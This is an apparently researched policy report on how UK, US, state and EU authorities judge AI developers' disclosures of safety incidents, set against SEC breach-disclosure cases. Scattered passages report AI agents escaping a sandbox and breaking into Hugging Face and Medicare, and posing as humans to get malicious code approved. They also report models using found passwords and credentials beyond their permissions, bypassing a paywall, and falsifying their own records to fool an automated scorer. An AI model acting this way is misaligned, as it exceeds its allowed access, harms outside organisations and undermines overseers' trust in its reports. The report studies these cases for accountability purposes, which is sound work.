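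AISI considers the main limitation of the test to be that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI concluded only that it was "possible" the model would attempt such attacks in the real world. AISI had some reason to take that possibility seriously, because in early August it had disclosed that agents in its own cyber tests, using Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent had posed as a human online while seeking approval to run malicious code, The Indian Express reported.

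British officials could not count on having such independent evidence. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had tested them, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again. A government that loses access to new models has to rely on the company's account or another government's.

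### Was it the words, the test or an incident?

| Date in 2026 | Warning, test or incident | Official action around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview after private talks with US officials | Bessent and Powell meet bank chiefs the same day |
| By 15 April | AISI publishes its first Mythos results | British ministers write to business leaders, citing AISI |
| May | AISI reports stronger results from Mythos Preview and a rival model | UK financial authorities issue a joint statement |
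| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Members of Congress and state officials demand answers from August |
| 7 August to 3 September | OpenAI warns about Astra, rates it Critical and begins releasing it | The US administration reviews the model privately |
| 24 September | Australia's prime minister announces the Medicare break-in | Australia reviews the incident and plans new duties for developers |
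| 28 September | AISI publishes its findings on Astra | The UK announces new plans on 12 October; two US senators call for stricter testing on 14 October |
| Around 1 December | AISI reports that Astra models broke into a hardened simulated network | The National Cyber Security Centre urges organisations to act immediately |

The company's word was enough to prompt the Treasury meeting, unless US officials had undisclosed test results. The British letter is harder to explain. AISI later described its April work as "pre-deployment testing", so ministers may have known some results before Anthropic's announcement. They cited the test as their evidence, which suggests that the test influenced them, but they may have cited it to justify a decision they had already made.

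In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans to contain incidents involving AI agents, and proposed changes to a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. He spoke two weeks after AISI published its Astra findings and 18 days after Albanese announced the Medicare break-in, so either could have prompted the plans. Their content suggests the break-in was the likelier cause, because incident reporting and containment deal with models that have already escaped control. Narayan also warned that a similar attack on the UK was "likely, if not inevitable", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*.

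Even then, the government's announcement included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told ITPro. Visible incidents seem to have moved British officials from advice on defence towards legal duties, but officials had not yet imposed any on developers.

US Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked for independent testing and federal standards two days after Narayan's speech (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They wanted agencies to test whether models could escape a sandbox. OpenAI's agents had already escaped one in July, so the senators didn't need AISI's findings to raise the question.

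Around the start of December, AISI published the test that GPT-6.2 Astra had passed in all 12 attempts, which removed some of the earlier doubt about defended systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the simulated network had stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-6 Astra also broke into it in every completed run. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that this didn't prove a model could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Its warning kept the tester's main caveats, unlike the ministers' letter in April.

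The NCSC's call to act clearly followed from the test, but the prime minister's reasons for speaking are less certain. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı* reports that AISI's findings reached him before he said on a Monday that it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI. The week before, an AI-assisted attack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions and cut off millions of people from many of its online benefit services. A summit on AI safety at Buckingham Palace was due that Friday. The test result, the attack and the summit all fell within about two weeks, and any of them could have prompted the speech.

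## What have securities regulators punished as playing down a security breach?

US securities law forbids companies from misleading investors, even with literally true statements. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces that law, has penalised companies for describing security breaches in phrases much like those AI developers use, such as "a limited number" and "may include". The SEC can demand a company's internal records and compare the published wording with what the company knew. Its cases became more directly relevant to AI developers in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public.

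### How can a true sentence be unlawful?

The law covers only material facts. Under a test that the Supreme Court set in 1976, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The Court explained in 1988 that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. A 1% chance of losing half a company's value is an average loss of 0.5%, so it may matter more to an investor than a certain loss of 0.1%. Courts weigh the two factors by judgment and don't actually multiply them.

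A company can lawfully keep quiet about many material facts. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the relevant part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule doesn't cover pure silence, though it does cover half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out. The Court compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

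Half-truths can easily get into risk factors, the part of a prospectus or annual report that lists what could go wrong. "Hackers could steal our customers' data" is true both before and after a theft, because hackers can strike again. But an investor who reads it after a theft will probably assume there hasn't been one.

The SEC fined the educational publisher Pearson $1 million in 2021 for playing down a data breach. Pearson had described a breach as a hypothetical risk when one had already happened. It had also told the press that the stolen records "may include" birth dates and email addresses, when it knew that they did.

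### Four victims of the same hack

Hackers working for a foreign state hid malicious code in three updates to Orion, network-management software made by SolarWinds, according to Holland & Knight's *Undeterred by the SolarWinds Storm* (2024). Installing the updates gave the hackers access to customers' systems. On 22 October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four companies the hackers had breached. Unisys, Avaya and Check Point had learned of the intrusions in 2020 and Mimecast in 2021, according to FX News Group's *SEC fines four cos nearly $7M for misleading disclosures*.

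| Company | What it told investors | What it knew | Why the SEC found this misleading | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys (IT services) | Cyberattacks were something that could happen | It had suffered two intrusions linked to the hack, and the attacker had taken gigabytes of data | It presented as hypothetical a risk that had already occurred | $4 million |
| Avaya (communications software) | The attacker had accessed a "limited number" of its emails | The attacker had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage | The partial account made the intrusion look smaller | $1 million |
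| Check Point (cybersecurity) | It encountered intrusions or attempts "from time to time", with no material harm | The attacker had been inside its network | Generic wording hid a specific intrusion | $995,000 |
| Mimecast (email security) | The attacker had downloaded a "limited number" of code repositories and accessed some encrypted credentials | The attacker had taken at least half the code for three parts of its service, and accessed credentials for about 31,000 customers | It left out the nature of the code and the number of credentials | $990,000 |

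The SEC charged the companies with negligence, so it did not have to show that anyone had meant to deceive investors. The companies settled without admitting or denying fault. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces Settlements with Four Issuers regarding Cybersecurity Disclosures* (2024) notes that the SEC credited all four with cooperating.

After the hack, Check Point and Unisys kept warnings similar to their earlier ones, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*. A reader comparing their reports from before and after the hack would have found little sign of it.

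Avaya and Mimecast disclosed their intrusions, but the SEC objected to what they omitted. "A limited number of repositories" may be an accurate count, but a few repositories can hold most of a product's code. OpenAI's press statement about the Medicare break-in has a similar weakness, because the word "included" covered program files that the statement did not mention.

Unisys paid about four times as much as any of the others. It was also charged over its disclosure controls, the procedures for getting information from staff to the people who write a company's filings. A charge like this makes it harder for executives to excuse a misleading statement by saying nobody told them. If OpenAI had been a public company in July, it might have had to explain why its leaders had not heard what its responders knew about the agents' message board.

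### Did the SEC judge with hindsight?

Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused their colleagues of "playing Monday morning quarterback" by using hindsight to pick out undisclosed details that, in their view, would not have mattered to a reasonable investor.

Peirce and Uyeda also pointed to the SEC's own 2023 rule on cyber incidents. As Mondaq summarises their argument, companies are meant to focus on an incident's impact under that rule, but in the four orders the SEC faulted companies for leaving out details of the incident itself. The two warned that companies afraid of such cases would fill their filings with trivial events, making serious ones harder to find.

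The complaint about hindsight is only partly fair. The SEC relied on what each company knew when it published, so it punished nobody for failing to foresee a later discovery. Hindsight is a bigger danger in judging materiality, because a detail can look more important once everyone knows how large the SolarWinds hack was.

The dissenters' argument is strongest for Avaya, which had disclosed its intrusion. Whether 145 files matter to an investor depends on what was in them. The argument is weaker for Unisys, because an IT company could lose customers if a foreign state's hackers stole gigabytes of its data, and Unisys's investors had no specific disclosure to weigh.

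### What happened in the SolarWinds case?

The SEC had sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It alleged that the company had overstated its precautions and then failed to fully disclose the hack, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from Recent SEC Cybersecurity Enforcement Actions*. In July 2024, three months before the four settlements, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the case.

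| Claim | Outcome in July 2024 |
|---|---|
| The risk factors were too generic, and SolarWinds should have updated them after early warning signs | Dismissed; the warnings were stark enough, and the company had not yet understood the signs |
| Its first report of the hack, in December 2020, played down the damage | Dismissed; the report gave a fair picture of what the company then knew |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts exaggerated its security | Dismissed as too vague for an investor to rely on |
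| It had inadequate accounting and disclosure controls | Dismissed |
| A "Security Statement" on its website misdescribed its password and access controls | Survived |

In the December report, SolarWinds wrote that the malicious code "could potentially allow" an attacker to compromise customers' servers. The SEC argued that this was misleading because the company knew of cases in which attackers had already done so. Engelmayer read the phrase in context. SolarWinds had filed the report two days after learning of the hack and had disclosed that as many as 18,000 customers might have installed the infected software. Investors took the news seriously, and the company's share price fell by about 25% over the next two days.

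The ruling is compatible with the cases against Unisys and Check Point. SolarWinds had investigated security incidents at two customers but had not found the link between them, whereas Unisys and Check Point knew that an attacker had been inside their systems. But the four settlements have much less authority than the ruling, because no court tested the SEC's reasoning in them.

Engelmayer's distinctions would help some AI developers and hurt others. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack was prompt and marked as preliminary, so a court would probably forgive much of what it left out. The claim that tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" is riskier because it is a specific statement about security controls, like those in SolarWinds' Security Statement, and OpenAI's responders already had evidence against it.

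The court let a securities fraud claim based on SolarWinds' Security Statement go ahead, even though the company wrote the statement for customers. A listed developer's system cards and safety framework could therefore matter as much as its prospectus, since investors can read those too. Vague promises are legally safer than specific ones. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" on safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A court would probably consider that too general to support a claim, whereas a statement like "We monitor every use of this model" is much easier to prove false.

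The SEC dropped the rest of the SolarWinds case in November 2025 and cannot bring it again. No court made a final ruling on whether the Security Statement was fraudulent.

### Does the SEC still stand by these cases?

The SEC has moved towards the dissenters' position. Perkins Coie's *Dissenting Commissioners’ Statement in SEC Cyber Disclosure Enforcement Actions* suggested soon after the settlements that the dissent might signal a change, and Uyeda became acting chair in January 2025. Both dissenters had also opposed the 2023 cyber rule as unnecessary and burdensome, according to Israel Desks' *December Edition 2025* (2025). In February 2025 the SEC set up an enforcement unit whose priorities include "fraudulent" cybersecurity disclosure, a narrower target than the negligence it charged in October 2024.

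When the SEC dropped the SolarWinds case, it said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. As far as the public record shows, it has not formally disowned its reasoning in the four orders. A developer that lied about a break-in would still risk SEC penalties, but one that carelessly left out the number of stolen files probably faces less risk than in 2024.

This could change while the SEC can still act on today's statements, because it generally has five years to seek a penalty. Shareholders can also sue without waiting for the SEC.

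### Which rules begin with a public offering?

The anti-fraud rules apply to private companies whenever they sell shares, including in private funding rounds. The SEC used those rules in 2018 against Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed its shares. OpenAI does not seem to have published a prospectus, but it could still be liable for misleading its investors. Outsiders would have trouble noticing misleading statements, since they rarely see what a private company tells its investors.

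A company making a public offering must also publicly file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus and its risk factors. SEC staff can ask for changes before any sale, but they don't vouch for the result. The cover page of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

Liability also becomes stricter, because people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company over a material misstatement or misleading omission in the registration statement without proving dishonesty or carelessness. Companies normally have some legal protection for their forecasts, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from it.

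After the offering, the company must file annual and quarterly reports. Under the 2023 rule, it must also report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But the SEC wrote that rule for companies that are victims of such incidents, and defines an incident as an unauthorised event on or through a company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. If OpenAI had been a listed company in July 2026, its agents' takeover of Artifactory, part of its own test environment, might have qualified. Their break-in at Medicare probably would not have, because the damage was to someone else's system.

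Materiality is an even larger gap. The day before Anthropic published its prospectus, it disclosed that Claude had bypassed a paywall and taken aggregate voter counts from the state of Georgia without human authorisation, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The counts were public information, and their loss would be immaterial to a company worth more than $1 trillion, but a safety official would still want to know that the model had ignored a barrier.

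### Anthropic's prospectus and its safety reports

Anthropic (2026) published its registration statement on 26 October. It had amended the document three times by 17 November, and its shares began trading two days later. The prospectus covers some of the same subjects as the company's system cards, risk reports and incident disclosures.

| Subject | Prospectus | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | A risk report rates misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" |
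| Break-ins | Four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, in sessions of about 10 to 34 hours | In July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three organisations; a malicious package ran on 15 systems |
| AI speeding up AI research | Anthropic has met its threshold, judging by what it expects from future models (10 November) | Mythos 5.2 is not considered to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (9 November) |

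"Existential" describes how bad an outcome could be, and "low" describes how likely Anthropic thinks it is, so the two words are compatible. Companies have an incentive to mention every danger in a prospectus, because a warning protects them if the worst happens. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter said that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Investors used to such lists may not give the word "existential" much weight.

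In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it says little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them. His complaint is about the law, which requires a prospectus to disclose what could hurt shareholders. Anthropic's safety reports cover more of the risks to other people.

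The account of the break-ins is franker than a typical risk factor. Anthropic disclosed that an early version of one model, faced with an impossible task, used a password it had found to gain administrator access. The model then collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Anthropic did not describe past events as mere possibilities here, as Unisys had. However, it attributed the models' being online to a partner's configuration error.

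NDTV called these failures "previously undisclosed". That seems wrong, since Anthropic had announced three break-ins in July and a fourth in September, though some details may have been new.

Anthropic changed its risk factor on AI-accelerated research more than once in 15 days. The threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions:

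| Version | Could Anthropic miss an acceleration? | Has it met the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify one until afterwards | It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | The same admission | It had met the threshold |

The October version presented something that had already happened as a possibility. If Anthropic already knew of the earlier failure, this was the same defect the SEC found in Unisys's filings. Anthropic corrected the wording 17 days before its shares began trading, so investors had time to read the correction. SEC staff may have asked for the change, but The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* cautions that companies also revise their filings for other reasons, such as new developments.

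The November verdicts on Mythos 5.2 and on Anthropic are compatible, because the system card assesses one model and the prospectus assesses the company's overall rate of progress. Anthropic's policy also lets it count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. But an official who read only the system card would have seen the verdict "not met, uncertain" the day before the company told investors "met". Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

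An earlier statement comes closer to a half-truth. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", the threshold. METR, which reviewed the unredacted report, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than 2" was accurate, but readers could not tell whether the factor was nearer 1.97 or 1.2. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

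Whether the difference was material to investors is a separate question. They may have welcomed it, since faster research could bring better products sooner as well as greater danger. In the same filing that disclosed the threshold, Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It sold the shares at $83, and they rose by more than 34% on their first day. The warning clearly didn't stop investors from buying, but too much else affected the price to tell from it how they read the disclosure.

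## Which laws govern what AI developers say about danger?

Securities law protects investors, so it doesn't stop a developer from misleading the public about a danger that wouldn't matter to shareholders. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that deal directly with statements about catastrophic AI risk. In the European Union, developers must report serious incidents to a regulator and answer its questions truthfully. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also pursue AI developers under its general ban on deceiving consumers.

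### What does California forbid?

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, these companies may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, and they may not mislead anyone about whether they do.

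A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A false statement about a smaller danger doesn't break this part of the law.

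The ban doesn't cover a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The people who wrote in July that OpenAI's tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" may have believed it, which would satisfy the good-faith condition. But OpenAI's incident responders already knew that agents had taken over part of that environment, so a prosecutor could argue that it was unreasonable to publish the claim without asking them. The prosecutor would also have to show that the claim concerned OpenAI's management of catastrophic risk and was more than a detail about one test.

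SB 53 doesn't define "materially". Courts could borrow the test from securities law, but they would have to replace the reasonable investor, perhaps with a reasonable official or member of the public.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a fine for one misleading statement would be no more than 0.2% of a company's revenue for the year.

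The law also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, and a system card can serve for this. For models it uses only internally, the developer sends summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public doesn't see them. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

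### Why didn't the Hugging Face attack count?

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

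According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for a report. The law's four definitions of a critical safety incident explain why.

| Type of incident | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
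| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | No known harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but with no known death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last definition comes closest to covering this case. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking, and the outside investigators found agents experimenting with false entries in their own records. OpenAI could argue that these were small trials aimed at an automated scorer and did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that accepts this argument has no report to file, so the state may never learn that there was a question about whether the incident had to be reported.

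Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists changes to the bill that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, added the good-faith exception, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A narrower definition reduces the number of trivial reports the state receives, but it also excludes most near misses, which are often the best warning of a disaster.

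On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models still in training or testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That would probably cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare, but probably not the case in which Claude got past a paywall in Georgia, because the voter counts behind it were public.

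### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a ban on misleading statements that closely follows California's.

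In 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which follows the same pattern, with a good-faith exception, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Attorneys general enforce all three laws. The New York and Illinois laws do not give members of the public a right to sue.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key date | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 |
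| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and Illinois start their reporting deadlines at different points, and Australia has yet to decide when its planned deadline will start. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished investigating. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company there that was still validating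 facts would therefore have to report before it finished investigating.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer is complying. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the developer has 30 days after receiving the audit to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state. The audits could help officials more than a higher fine would, because officials can't penalise a misleading statement until someone compares it with the company's records.

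The state laws also face federal opposition. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that discourages states from regulating AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). An order alone can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override one, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

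### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it was treating as High in cybersecurity, apparently without the protections against misalignment that its framework lists for that level. Under SB 53, a developer's failure to follow its own framework is itself a violation.

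OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance." It relied on the note in its system card, which called the framework's wording ambiguous and limited the protections to models with long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The two sides also disagreed about the model's abilities. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy tests (indirect measures of an ability it could not test directly), and that its internal experts agreed. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

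California's attorney general could have pursued the complaint in three ways. The simplest would have been to charge OpenAI with failing to comply with its framework. The text of SB 53 applies the good-faith exception to statements, not to this violation, so an honest misreading would not automatically have excused the company. But the state would still have had to persuade a court that the framework required the protections, and the framework's ambiguity would have helped OpenAI.

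A charge that OpenAI misled the public about its compliance would be harder to prove, because the company disclosed its interpretation and the reasons for it in the system card on the day of the release.

The remaining possibility is that the system card changed the framework. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. To determine whether OpenAI changed the framework, a court would have to decide whether the original sentence already required autonomy as well. If it did not, OpenAI added that condition in a footnote to the system card.

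The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public finding or penalty seems to have followed. The state may have investigated privately or given the case a low priority, so the lack of public action doesn't show that it accepted OpenAI's interpretation.

The dispute shows that a vague commitment can be hard to enforce even after a law makes it binding. If OpenAI had promised these protections for "every model that we treat as High in cybersecurity", an investigator would only need to check whether it had applied them. With the disputed wording, the investigator must also establish whether autonomy was a condition, how to measure it, and who gets the benefit of the doubt if nobody can measure it. OpenAI wrote the framework, chose the proxy tests and employed the experts who judged the results.

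SB 53 may even encourage vagueness. A large developer has to describe how it approaches thresholds and safeguards, but the law doesn't specify how precise the description must be. A developer risks a penalty if it breaks a clear promise, so its lawyers have a reason to keep promises vague. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, made a related point, that the law requires little more than a safety plan of the company's choice and honesty about it. Vague promises will also be a problem for auditors in Illinois, although they can at least report that a promise is too vague to check.

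### What must developers tell the European Union?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce serious risks. They must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" and say what they have done to correct the problem. Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

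A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Signatories send the AI Office a model report when they put a model on the market. They must explain why they consider the model's risks acceptable and identify foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning would no longer hold, so stating only that the model is "below the threshold" would not meet the requirement.

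The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of serious harm. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in.

The Commission can also demand information from developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and a warning that the developer can be fined for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers. If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales,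 3% would be $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

"Incomplete" is the most demanding of the three words. If the Commission had asked for everything OpenAI's model obtained from the Medicare portal, the company's press statement would have been an incomplete answer because it left out program files, even if no one had drawn a false conclusion from it.

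This rule covers answers to the Commission. Unlike California's law, the AI Act has no general ban on misleading public statements, so a developer could send the AI Office a full account and publish a much milder one.

### What has the Commission done with its powers?

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It sent its first requests on 29 August, asking leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on the market. It asked more than 30 other companies about copyright and training data.

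Hennis (2026) says in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act may not have required the serious-incident report OpenAI filed. OpenAI filed no report about a separate event, the "RubyGems" incident. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of that event and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The article's headline suggests that OpenAI broke the rules, but its text says the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

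In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, announced that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the requests as the first real test of the EU's AI rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays that report, the AI Office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

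Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had followed up with more specific questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. She said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that she thought the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

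A regulator can receive an accurate report of every incident a company has noticed and still underestimate the problem. The Commission's question about the total number of incidents addresses this better than another request for details of the Hugging Face attack would have.

The Commission received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

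Any proceedings will have to deal with an exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to a model still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but would once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. The companies have a plausible defence to this argument, since the model that did most of the damage was never on sale. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the escapes show poor risk assessment during the research itself.

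### When does the FTC consider a statement deceptive?

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. It is material if it is likely to affect which products consumers buy or how they use them. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone was deceived.

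The test depends on the overall impression, so a true sentence can fail it. Suppose a developer advertises an AI agent that "stays within the limits you set" after its own tests showed that the agent ignores limits when a task is impossible. The claim may hold for nearly every task, but a business choosing an agent to run on its network would want to know about the exceptions. Disclosing them on page 90 of a system card might not correct the impression the advertisement created.

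The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency had opened the inquiry that summer (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). An official told ABC News that the inquiry covered "unfair or deceptive acts" and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

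Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed both companies, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency asked for marketing materials as well as documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Investigators can use these to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. The FTC has not said which statements, if any, it considers deceptive.

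The FTC usually responds to a deceptive claim with an order against the company, and can seek civil penalties if the company later breaks the order. A developer might therefore pay nothing for its first misleading claim but have to document its safety claims for years.

States have their own consumer-protection laws and sometimes move faster. In the August letter from 15 attorneys general, the Iowa Attorney General's Office warned OpenAI that it might have broken such laws and told it to preserve all material about its "public statements" on the attack. Drafts of those statements could show whether someone removed a fact before publication. In October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law. Florida had already sued in June over the dangers of ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public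 safety risks* (2026). The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations, since it would take 100 at that rate to reach $1 million, California's maximum for one.

### One sentence under each law

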